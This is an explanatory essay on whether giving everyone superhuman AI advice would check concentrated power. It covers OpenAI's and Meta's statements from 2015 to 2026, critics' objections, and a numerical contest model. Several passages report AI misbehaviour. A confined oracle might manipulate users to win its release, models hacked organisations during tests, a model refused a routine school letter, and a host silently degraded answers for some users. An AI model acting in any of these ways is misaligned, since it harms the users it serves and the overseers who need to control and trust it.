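# Giving everyone superhuman AI advice as a check on concentrated power

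## The proposal and what must be true for it to work

Universal access to superhuman AI advice is a proposal for keeping advanced AI from making its owners dominant. Every person, firm and government would be able to use an equally capable AI advisor, so nobody could get far ahead of everyone else by having the only one. OpenAI's founders argued along these lines when they launched the company in 2015. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued for a version of it in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

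The proposal is meant to check concentrated power, a state in which one person or small group can impose its will on everyone else without effective resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, over other people's resistance if necessary, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. They reserve "extreme" for cases where AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and the result then sustains itself, so that nobody can contest or reverse it. Much of the difficulty with the proposal arises because power in this sense is relative, so a tool that makes everyone more capable may not change who prevails when two people want incompatible things.

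### Advising and acting

A superhuman advisor is an AI system that gives better answers and plans than the best human experts and leaves the user to decide whether to act on them. A shopkeeper might ask it how to respond to a lawsuit, or a health ministry might ask how to stop an outbreak. The advisor only gives advice, so someone else has to find the money and staff to carry it out.

Older writing on AI safety calls a system of this kind an oracle, which the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom held that each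 type could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle that writes a finished computer program has done nearly all of a genie's work, since the user only has to run it. Zuckerberg's own example is an agent that plans recipes and also orders the ingredients, so his proposal already goes beyond advice.

The distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts still matters for who ends up with power. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. The user's means therefore limit what the advice can do. An AI that acts supplies its own labour. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar attributes much of the danger to that labour. She points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that a group with a large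 enough AI workforce could attempt something on that scale without persuading anyone to join.

Advice alone could still give its only holder a great deal of power. Courts, markets and wars reward being better than the opponent, so someone who always has the better plan wins more than their share and can use the gains in the next contest. They can also extend their lead by asking the advisor how to build a better one. Hadshar describes an extreme case in which an actor has such an advantage in skilled thinking that it could persuade others to cede power or secretly build up a military force. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might turn on them. A ruler with a superhuman advisor could stop relying on these people for advice but would still need them to obey orders.

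How much any of this matters depends on how much good advice can achieve. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that even the most capable AI will be limited in how well it can predict events and replace strategic decisions. If Brenner is right, a monopoly on advice is worth less than the argument implies, and so is breaking that monopoly.

### Two versions of the claim

Universal access means that every person, firm and government can use an advisor of the same capability. The phrase covers two different claims about what would follow from such access.

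The weak version of the claim is that universal access prevents one actor from pulling ahead by being the only one with the advisor. The strong version is that universal access makes power more equal than it was before anyone had the advisor. The weak version can be true while the strong one is false. If everyone gets the advisor but the rich benefit more from it than the poor, society becomes more unequal than it is now, though still less unequal than if one actor had a monopoly.

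Zuckerberg makes both claims without separating them. He makes the strong one in his example about courts. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when litigants often differ in skill and resources. His example about business supports only the weaker claim. If only one firm had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if every firm had it, the economy would become more dynamic and prosperity would spread more widely. All of that could happen even if the largest firms remained the largest.

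Jeremy Daly, in a critique of the essay, doubts the courtroom example. He argues that court outcomes depend on evidence and money, and that an AI drafting endless motions for each side may make the case more expensive without changing who wins. The marketing news site PPC Land objects in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* that Zuckerberg's examples compare one party having the AI with everyone having it equally, and omit the case in between, where access is broad but unequal.

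That middle case is the likely one, because giving everyone "the same capability" is harder than it sounds. Two people can use the same model and get advice of different quality, since answers usually improve with inference compute, the computing used when a model answers rather than during training. Zuckerberg would give billions of people a free version and auction additional compute. Daly objects that Zuckerberg uses the word "access" both for an assistant that plans weekend recipes and for the computing needed to discover a drug.

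### Three ways to provide it

A company can run the advisor on its own computers and offer it over the internet as a commercial service, either paid or free. The company is then the host, the party that runs the advisor and can change, monitor or withdraw it. Price and the company's terms determine how much access each person gets.

A government can offer the advisor as a public service, like schooling, by running the system itself or buying it from a company. This removes price as a barrier. But it also makes the state the host, or at least the host's largest customer, and the state is one of the powers the advisor should help citizens resist.

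The remaining way is for the developer to publish open weights, the model's numerical parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. A host can then cut users off or read their questions only if they rent the hardware from it. But nobody can keep the model from criminals either, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Running a large model also takes chips and electricity, which are very unevenly spread, as the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* observes of South-East Asia.

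### Five conditions

However people get the advisor, the proposal depends on five things, which are easier to state with two more terms. The public baseline is the most capable AI available to everyone at a given time. A private edge is any capability above that baseline that only some actors have.

1. People can turn advice into power.
2. Defenders gain at least as much from the advisor as attackers do.
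3. The host does not use the advisor for its own ends.
4. The refusal policy (the rules that settle which requests the advisor declines, and for whom) does not favour some users over others.
5. Nobody holds a large private edge.

A tenant might learn from the advisor exactly how to beat a landlord in court but be unable to afford the days off work. The strong version needs people with few resources, like this tenant, to gain proportionally more from advice than people with many. Whether they could is partly a matter of arithmetic. The weak version needs much less, only that some rivals of the would-be monopolist can act on what they learn, and a handful of large firms and states might be enough. If so, giving ordinary citizens access helps the weak version only to the extent that their votes, strikes and lawsuits are part of the resistance. Access also doesn't determine who collects the gains.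 One route to dominance that Stead and Hobbs list is a developer that makes its AI widely available and, because of how the market works, captures almost all of the economic benefit.

Zuckerberg expects that giving everyone a cybersecurity superintelligence would leave systems safer than they are today, because their owners would find and fix the flaws. The opposite could happen where an attack takes few resources but the defence has to cover everybody. For example, one person with a pathogen can harm millions of people who never consulted the advisor. Such a failure would also worsen the concentration of power that the proposal is meant to check, because frightened people would want someone to restrict access to dangerous knowledge, and whoever restricted it would gain power.

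Hadshar's invented scenario of the 2030s shows how a host could undermine the check on power while access stayed wide. A leading AI company wants to merge with a competitor, and citizens ask their personal AI advisors about it. Most of these advisors run on less advanced versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. The scenario isn't evidence that hosts will behave this way, but it shows that counting users would not reveal it if they did. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. This would prevent a host from reading users' questions, but the host could still shape the answers.

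Refusals can give some users an advantage over others in two ways. A host may exempt some customers from a rule, which is overt favouritism. A rule that applies to everyone can also favour some users. For example, if an advisor refuses to discuss explosives with anyone, an army is not held back because it has its own chemists.

The private edge condition is closest to the original worry, since an actor with a much better advisor than the public's is close to being a monopolist. How large an edge is too large depends on the contest. A few weeks' lead might be decisive in financial trading but matter little in a lawsuit that lasts years. The edge may come from an unreleased model or from spending more on inference compute. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, worries in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that as systems grow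 larger and more expensive, the few who can afford them may capture all the economic value the systems generate.

The five conditions conflict, so it is hard for one arrangement to satisfy them all. To keep defenders ahead, Zuckerberg would give them more compute and sometimes more advanced models, and would show governments new models during training. This would give the state an advantage that the public doesn't have. With open weights, users don't depend on a host, but they can also remove any refusal policy. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?*, a textbook summary, describes a general trade-off in which wide availability raises the risk of misuse by members of the public and tight control raises the risk of misuse by those at the top.

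### The assumption behind all five

These conditions all presuppose that the advice is sound and that humans control the system giving it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom separates the control problem (how to design AI that does what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good). Universal access addresses the political problem.

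Restricting the system to advice does not solve the control problem either. Even a perfectly confined system that only answers questions affects the world through its answers, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out, and one with its own goals could choose answers that manipulate its users or eventually lead to its release. With universal access, such a system would advise every ministry and company board, and rivals who normally catch each other's mistakes would all get the same bad advice.

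This is the main objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column published the day after Zuckerberg's essay. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Meta's competitor Anthropic, calls concentration of AI power "terrifying" but thinks Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. The columnist cannot see how such events are a reason to improve the models faster and give them to more people at once.

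Zuckerberg replies that people will not trust their affairs to an agent that works against them, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, developers will by then have solved the problem of aligning AI with what its users want. This does not follow, because mass adoption would show only that people trust the agents, and users are badly placed to judge whether an advisor that surpasses every expert deserves that trust. Zuckerberg also expects many agents with different goals to check one another, which would help if they failed independently, but copies of one model may well fail together.

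Alexander made an early form of the objection in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He wrote that people argue over who will "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave, when we have no right to expect that anybody will have usable control of the first one. He granted that openness would prevent sole possession if AI progressed slowly and were easy to control. Some supporters of wide access don't rely on it for safety. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wants general AI in as many hands as possible and adds that OpenAI must also make safe systems and keep working on technical alignment. The proposal can therefore still answer the political problem, provided somebody else solves the control problem.

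### What each kind of evidence can show

Advocates' documents show what a company promises and which version of the claim it relies on, but they cannot establish that any of the conditions holds. Theoretical models can show what follows from assumptions about unequal resources, attack and defence, or the race for a private advantage, but not whether those assumptions are realistic.

Experiments can partly test whether people can turn advice into power. Researchers can give the same AI to people of unequal skill or means and see who gains more, but this measures performance at a task rather than power over other people. Case reports from countries that give everyone an assistant are closer to the proposal. They can describe the terms and how many people use the assistant, but they provide little evidence of its effects unless they can be compared with a similar country that didn't provide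 one.

Trials can measure how much AI helps an attacker or a defender under set conditions. Incident reports can show that attacks have happened outside the laboratory, but not how often, because victims keep quiet and failed attacks may leave no trace. Similarly, an experiment can show that a host could change its users' opinions without their noticing, and an incident can show that one did. But a lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened when the host keeps the records.

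Rules and government orders show who, on paper, decides the refusal policy and who is exempt from it, while surveys and public panels show what people say they would accept. Finding out whether the advisor treats its users alike requires a test that sends it the same requests from different kinds of account. Researchers can measure how long a public model takes to match the best private one, but only for models whose owners disclose them. Experiments in which AI agents of unequal quality bargain can estimate how much the weaker model disadvantages its user, although these agents act for their users, whereas a user could overrule an advisor.

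Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that outperform experts in some fields but not others. A result carries over to superhuman advice only if its cause would persist even with a better advisor. A user's lack of money would persist. Novices might no longer struggle to ask the right question, but they could find it even harder to tell a good answer from a bad one.

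## What its advocates have said, from OpenAI's launch in 2015 to 2026

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, it had not yet built any AI, but its founders already argued for giving AI to everyone. OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The company encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world.

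OpenAI's launch announcement was originally more cautious than the version now on its site. The founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which copied the announcement on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which quoted it a day later. The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends at "as possible". The missing "safely" matters because somebody has to judge what is safe, and in 2015 the founders meant to do that themselves.

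### Many AIs against one "Dr. Evil"

The founders explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in a launch interview that Scott Alexander quotes at length in Slate Star Codex. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, said the choice was between many AIs and a few, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether publishing everything would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract Dr. Evil if he got hold of it.

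The argument works only if the well-meaning majority's AIs are roughly as capable as a bad actor's. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made this point in March 2016 while drafting answers for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, and added that he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers. His draft is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public mainly through that lawsuit.

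The same emails show that the founders did not plan to share decisions about the technology as widely as its use. Altman first suggested the project to Musk in May 2015, arguing that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk and the technology billionaires Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

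In November Altman privately proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Three weeks later he made a broader promise in public, telling Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

### From published models to hosted ones

Alexander replied to the interview with an essay that soon reached the founders. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who discovers how to build AI but waits to switch it on until she has tested it. If she has published her work, a careless rival, Dr. Amoral, can download it and switch it on at once, so the most careless person in the world decides when AI is switched on. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments.

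Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, largely accepted the point. He wrote that if AI made a sudden leap to superhuman ability, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he argued. He took "Open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and thought the company could keep the science to itself. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

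That exchange became important when Musk sued. In his complaint, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that he had known the mission did not mean open-sourcing general AI, though the main text of its post cuts the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. Both sides had reasons to be selective with their evidence, and Musk by then owned a competitor. But the email was written years before the dispute, so it is good evidence of what the founders thought in 2016. Yet in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI still told the public that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

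OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but by OpenAI's account the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, and in 2017 they realised that they would need billions of dollars a year. They agreed to create a for-profit company but fell out over who would run it. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. The founders had started OpenAI to prevent one party from controlling AI, and Brockman and Sutskever were now afraid that Musk would. They wrote to him that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could "become a dictator", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts.

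OpenAI made its retreat from openness official in its 2018 Charter. It still promised to use any influence over general AI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power", but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It also pledged that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This pledge is hard to reconcile with the founders' preference for many AIs. Cooperating may well be the safer way to build a dangerous technology, since a race rewards haste, but it leaves one fewer developer to check the leader.

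GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, was the first prominent case of OpenAI withholding its work. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but released only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academics in the field reacted mostly negatively and that some thought OpenAI only wanted media attention.

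OpenAI then published larger versions in stages over nine months while outside partners studied the risks. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but said it could not know of every threat. In 2026 Altman called the original worry "misplaced". He is right about GPT-2, but nobody could have recalled the weights if the worry had been justified, and OpenAI's next decision depended on that fact.

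OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Instead, customers used an API to send text to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that published weights would have helped few people except bigger companies. Finally, a developer can respond to misuse of a model it hosts but cannot take back one it has published. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch and cut off customers whose products caused harm.

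Some evidence supports the safety reason. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. The hackers could have avoided both companies by running a published model on their own hardware. Because OpenAI hosted the models, it could see what the hackers were doing and shut them out, and a host can do the same to any other user. From 2020 OpenAI offered its flagship models to the public as a service, though it kept publishing some others, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

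### Four things people mean by "democratising AI"

OpenAI could stop publishing its best models and still say that it was spreading AI widely, because its aim had always been ambiguous. The popular phrase "democratising AI" was ambiguous too. By 2016 Microsoft was using it to mean building AI into products that anyone could buy. *Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors, separates four meanings: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits, or its governance, meaning the decisions about how companies build and release it.

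These aims can conflict. Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders develop AI, but it also overrides citizens if most of them would rather restrict a dangerous model. Seger and her co-authors warn against equating democratisation with wider access, and they give governance the main role because somebody has to settle the trade-offs among the other three. By this classification, OpenAI's move from published weights to an API meant outsiders could use its product but no longer develop it, and OpenAI had never offered them a part in governance.

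### The argument returns in 2026

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. He promises access for everyone and says key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He doesn't specify those processes or name a body that could overrule OpenAI. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI will have to trade some of its users' empowerment for society's resilience, but he doesn't say who would decide when that was necessary.

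Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new principles with the 2018 Charter and found that they omit the pledge to stop competing and help a safer rival. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* criticises Altman for presenting many users, rather than many competing companies, as the alternative to a few dominant companies. It argues that this lets OpenAI describe the result as decentralisation while remaining a central supplier.

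In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) set a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They want many people, companies and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power", and they favour an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work fell behind. But their first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, which they hope will be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI's staff would presumably use it before the public did, so the company could have a large private advantage even if everyone had a personal AGI.

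Boaz Barak gives the most political version of the argument in a July essay on Windows on Theory, published after a discussion with Altman. Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, but he presents the views as his own. He opposes a monopoly on intelligence even if the AI is well-behaved, because he thinks it would amount to a benevolent dictator. He writes that the risks are real, but that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms, as in the McCarthy period, when there were actual Soviet spies. He also doubts that society can reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

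Barak takes as his model the hobbyists of the 1970s who turned the computer from a corporate mainframe into a personal machine. He acknowledges that computers got smaller and cheaper while AI systems are getting larger and more expensive, which weakens the comparison. He says people and legislators can still choose a decentralised outcome, but he doesn't set out the laws or institutions that would produce one.

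Zuckerberg's August essay for Meta is much more specific. He had introduced its main theme in a Wall Street Journal article in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He mainly argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. He therefore wants several leading labs whose models have different values, in addition to users' agents that check one another. He complains that one rival's model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

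Zuckerberg concludes that the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons. He wants Meta and other labs to commit the "significant majority" of their computing to people's own goals, with the rest available for AI that improves itself. On the day the essay was published, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. It also promised to release the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg also gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, so that he is not the sole decision-maker. The board is a modest check in a company that he acknowledges is founder-controlled.

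The five statements differ most over decisions:

| Statement | Who gets to use the AI | Who gets weights or research | Who owns it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Everyone | Everyone, by default | A non-profit | The founders and their board |
| Altman, April 2026 | Everyone | No specific promise | OpenAI | "Democratic processes", with no details |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Everyone on Earth | "Open ecosystems", with no details | OpenAI | OpenAI, with public oversight and perhaps an international body |
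| Windows on Theory, July 2026 | More than the government and a few labs | Regrets that the US lags on open weights | Not discussed | No single party |
| Meta, August 2026 | Everyone, with extra computing for those who pay | Everyone, for some models | Meta | Users choose goals, and Meta's board approves release criteria |

### Access to a company's AI

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, criticised Zuckerberg's plan over ownership. He called it "home ownership in a company town", according to Shimabukuro (2026), an AI-assisted round-up of reactions to Zuckerberg's essay. Goertzel argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, Meta has given everyone access but still controls the system.

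Open weights partly address this concern, since a user with suitable hardware can run the model without depending on the company that made it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI. But Lane thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, and he wants as much competition as possible. In the same report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the whole approach because he doubts anyone could control such systems, and he calls for a pause.

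Other critics questioned Zuckerberg's motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes his future as "primarily good for Meta". Platformer matches his policy proposals to the company's business. Faster approval for data centres would help Meta rent out computing, and looser limits on training data would help it in court against writers and artists. Legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, would let Meta learn from rivals that are ahead of it. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

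OpenAI's statements also serve its business, since a company that sells access to AI would want customers everywhere whatever it believed about concentrated power. Altman writes that buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and he explains the purchases by a belief in universal prosperity.

An advocate with a stake in the outcome can still be right, but outsiders can learn little from a company's promise about what it will do once keeping that promise becomes expensive. OpenAI's history is the best available evidence on this. By the time it stopped publishing its best models, they had become valuable to sell, costly to run and easier to misuse. OpenAI gave all of these as reasons, and nothing in the record shows which was decisive. Meta has not yet faced the same choice with a superhuman model.

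Even if a company kept its promise, that would not show that wide access restrains anyone. Advocates support that claim mostly by analogy. Zuckerberg cites the Wright brothers' bicycle shop, Barak cites the personal computer, and Altman and Pachocki cite the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, which lengthened the day and took over some of the hardest housework. Electricity made people better off, but it gave them no more say over the company that supplied it.

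### Public ownership and a research commons

Much of rural America got its power lines after 1935 from customer-owned cooperatives that the federal government supported with loans. Several advocates want something similar for AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued since 2023 for a public option, in which a government agency would build models and answer for them to elected officials. The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and advocates, asks for universal access, public accountability and AI resources that stay public permanently. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses "public AI" more broadly, to include work by non-profits and open-source developers. It builds open-source AI itself, so it has a stake too.

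These proposals address ownership and governance, which the companies mostly keep for themselves. Having the state host a model is less worrying if that model competes with private ones. A citizen who distrusted the government model's advice about a tax dispute could ask a company's model, or the other way around. This would work only if the public model were nearly as good as the private ones.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, proposed a different kind of institution: a research commons where scientists from many institutions could work with the most advanced models and enough computing to study them. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its AI's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, and reversed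 it after researchers objected. Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

A commons would help more people develop AI, more than it would help people use it, so it would do little directly for the shopkeeper with a lawsuit. It could help her indirectly if independent researchers found faults in her AI advisor or founded companies that offered a better one. Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money for the commons, but he concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest private labs. Those labs would probably still own the strongest models.

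## Theory: whether equal advice gives equal power

In the courtroom example from Meta's essay, it would plainly be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer and could win while being wrong on the merits. Zuckerberg predicts that giving everyone such a lawyer would make courts fairer than they are today. Whether he is right depends on how the advice combines with the money, time and skill each side already has.

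### A simple model of a contest

Suppose a party's chance of winning is its strength, meaning everything that helps it win, divided by the total strength of both sides. Economists use this formula for contests such as lobbying and lawsuits, where the stronger side usually but not always wins. A company with 100 units of strength facing a customer with 1 unit wins 100 times out of 101, or 99.0% of the time.

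Now suppose that advice multiplies strength by ten, because a better plan gets more out of every dollar and hour. If only the company has the advisor, its strength rises to 1,000 and it wins 99.9% of the time. If both sides have it, their strengths are 1,000 and 10, and the company wins 99.0% of the time, as before. The multiplier cancels out, so a thousandfold multiplier would also leave the odds unchanged.

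Advice might instead add a fixed amount of strength, as a competent lawyer does for someone who had none. If it adds 100 units to each side, their strengths are 200 and 101, and the company's chance of winning falls to 66.4%. Better advice then makes the contest more equal, and if it adds 1,000 units to each side, the company's chance falls to 52.4%.

| Who has the advisor | Company's chance if advice multiplies strength by 10 | Company's chance if advice adds 100 units |
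|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Only the company | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Only the customer | 90.9% | 49.8% |
| Both | 99.0% | 66.4% |

Universal access to AI advice stops one actor from pulling ahead, whether advice multiplies the power people already have or adds to it. The stronger claim, that universal access makes power more equal than before, is true only if advice adds to power.

Sharing the advisor matters most between parties that start out equal. If advice multiplies strength by ten and only one of two equals has it, that party wins 90.9% of the time. Sharing the advisor brings this back to 50%. Sharing helps the customer far less, raising her chance against the company from 0.1% to 1.0%. Universal access therefore does more to protect other large firms and states against a monopolist than to protect ordinary citizens.

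Even so, a small chance of winning can matter a lot to people who get many tries. Suppose a hundred customers bring separate cases against the company, and one win is enough to strike down an unfair contract term. If the cases are independent, the customers have a 63% chance of at least one win when both sides have the advisor, and a 9.5% chance when only the company does.

The model so far ignores which side is right, although that was the point of Zuckerberg's example. One way to include it is to multiply each side's strength by the merit of its case. If the customer's case is three times as good as the company's, she wins 2.9% of the time without advice, and still 2.9% if advice multiplies both sides' strength by the same factor. If advice instead adds 100 units to each side before merit is applied, she wins 60.2% of the time. Outcomes are then more just, as Zuckerberg predicts, because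 the advice makes up for most of the gap in resources.

Good advice could also reduce the role of luck. Underdogs often win because the favourite blunders, so if neither side blunders, the stronger one will win more often. If each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, a simple way to represent this effect is to square both strengths before calculating the shares. A party twice as strong as its opponent then wins 80% of the time instead of 66.7%. Shared advice could therefore make a contest less equal even if both sides benefited equally from it.

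### Where advice adds and where it multiplies

These figures are invented, so they cannot show which assumption fits a real dispute. But a reader can make a reasonable guess from what the weaker side lacks.

Advice probably adds a fixed amount of power where people lack knowledge and need little else. Someone appealing a parking fine or disputing a hospital bill can often win with one well-argued letter, and the other side gains little by sending a hundred. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to help ordinary users in cases like these by challenging unfair charges, comparing prices and negotiating terms. Now, it is mostly the wealthy who buy this kind of help, from lawyers and brokers.

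Advice probably multiplies existing strength when a plan's value depends on the resources available to carry it out. In a price war, two firms may both know the best strategy, but the one with more cash can sell at a loss for longer. Two election campaigns may both know which voters to persuade, but the richer one can reach more of them. A brilliant plan for a tank division is useless to a country without tanks. Such contests matter much more to concentrated power than disputes over parking fines do, which weakens the case for the strong version.

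Equal advice could help or hurt the poorer side in a lawsuit. In a small-claims court with short hearings, knowing what to say may be most of what it takes to win. In a large commercial case, each side can keep making work for the other, and Jeremy Daly's worry about endless AI-drafted motions applies. The poorer side would then run out of money for hearings and experts first, so equal advice could leave it worse off than before. A court could prevent some of this by limiting how much each side may file.

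However, judges and juries limit how far good advocacy can carry a bad case. The Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário points out that Meta keeps losing American cases over harm to minors despite having the best lawyers available. The model therefore probably overestimates what the richer side can achieve, and also what the only owner of a superintelligent lawyer could.

### When both sides have an advisor but one has a better one

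Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine how people could differ in what they get from AI even when everyone has access to it. They write about agents, which act for their users, and they separate three dimensions:

- **Availability** is whether a person can get an agent at all, and whether they can actually use it given its price, its language and their own digital skills.
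- **Quality** is how well each agent performs. It includes intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and the outside tools and data that the agent can use.
- **Quantity** is how many agents a person can run.

Giving everyone a free AI advisor mainly equalises access. Richer users can still buy better advice and more of it, even when everyone uses the same model, because extra inference compute lets the model reason for longer or try several approaches at once. A company preparing for a trial against a customer could run hundreds of copies to look for weaknesses in the customer's case, while the customer, using the free version, might run one.

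It isn't clear how much of an advantage this would be. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance, especially on harder tasks. They also cite findings that the gains shrink when agents are very similar, because they increasingly duplicate one another's work. Several weaker but varied agents can sometimes outperform a single better one. For many purposes, a cheap agent may be good enough.

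Suppose, in the contest model, that every tenfold increase in resources doubles the value of a party's advice. The company has a hundred times the customer's resources, so its advice is worth four times as much as hers. If advice multiplies her strength by ten and the company's by forty, the company wins 99.8% of the time. She is worse off than when nobody had an advisor, but better off than if only the company had one. If advice instead adds 100 units to her strength and 400 to the company's, the company wins 83.2% of the time. So when advice adds to strength rather than multiplying it, the customer can gain a great deal even from a clearly inferior advisor.

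Zuckerberg expects his planned auction of extra computing to direct capacity to the uses people collectively value most. Daly replies that an auction directs it to whoever pays the most. If computing stays scarce, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there will be no need to auction it.

Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that sharing models widely will not spread power while a few large cloud companies decide who gets the computing to run them. She cites an estimate that these companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing. She suggests requiring them to serve all customers without discrimination, under rules like those for telephone networks and other utilities. Such rules would stop a cloud company from shutting out a rival, but they wouldn't help a customer who couldn't afford the going rate.

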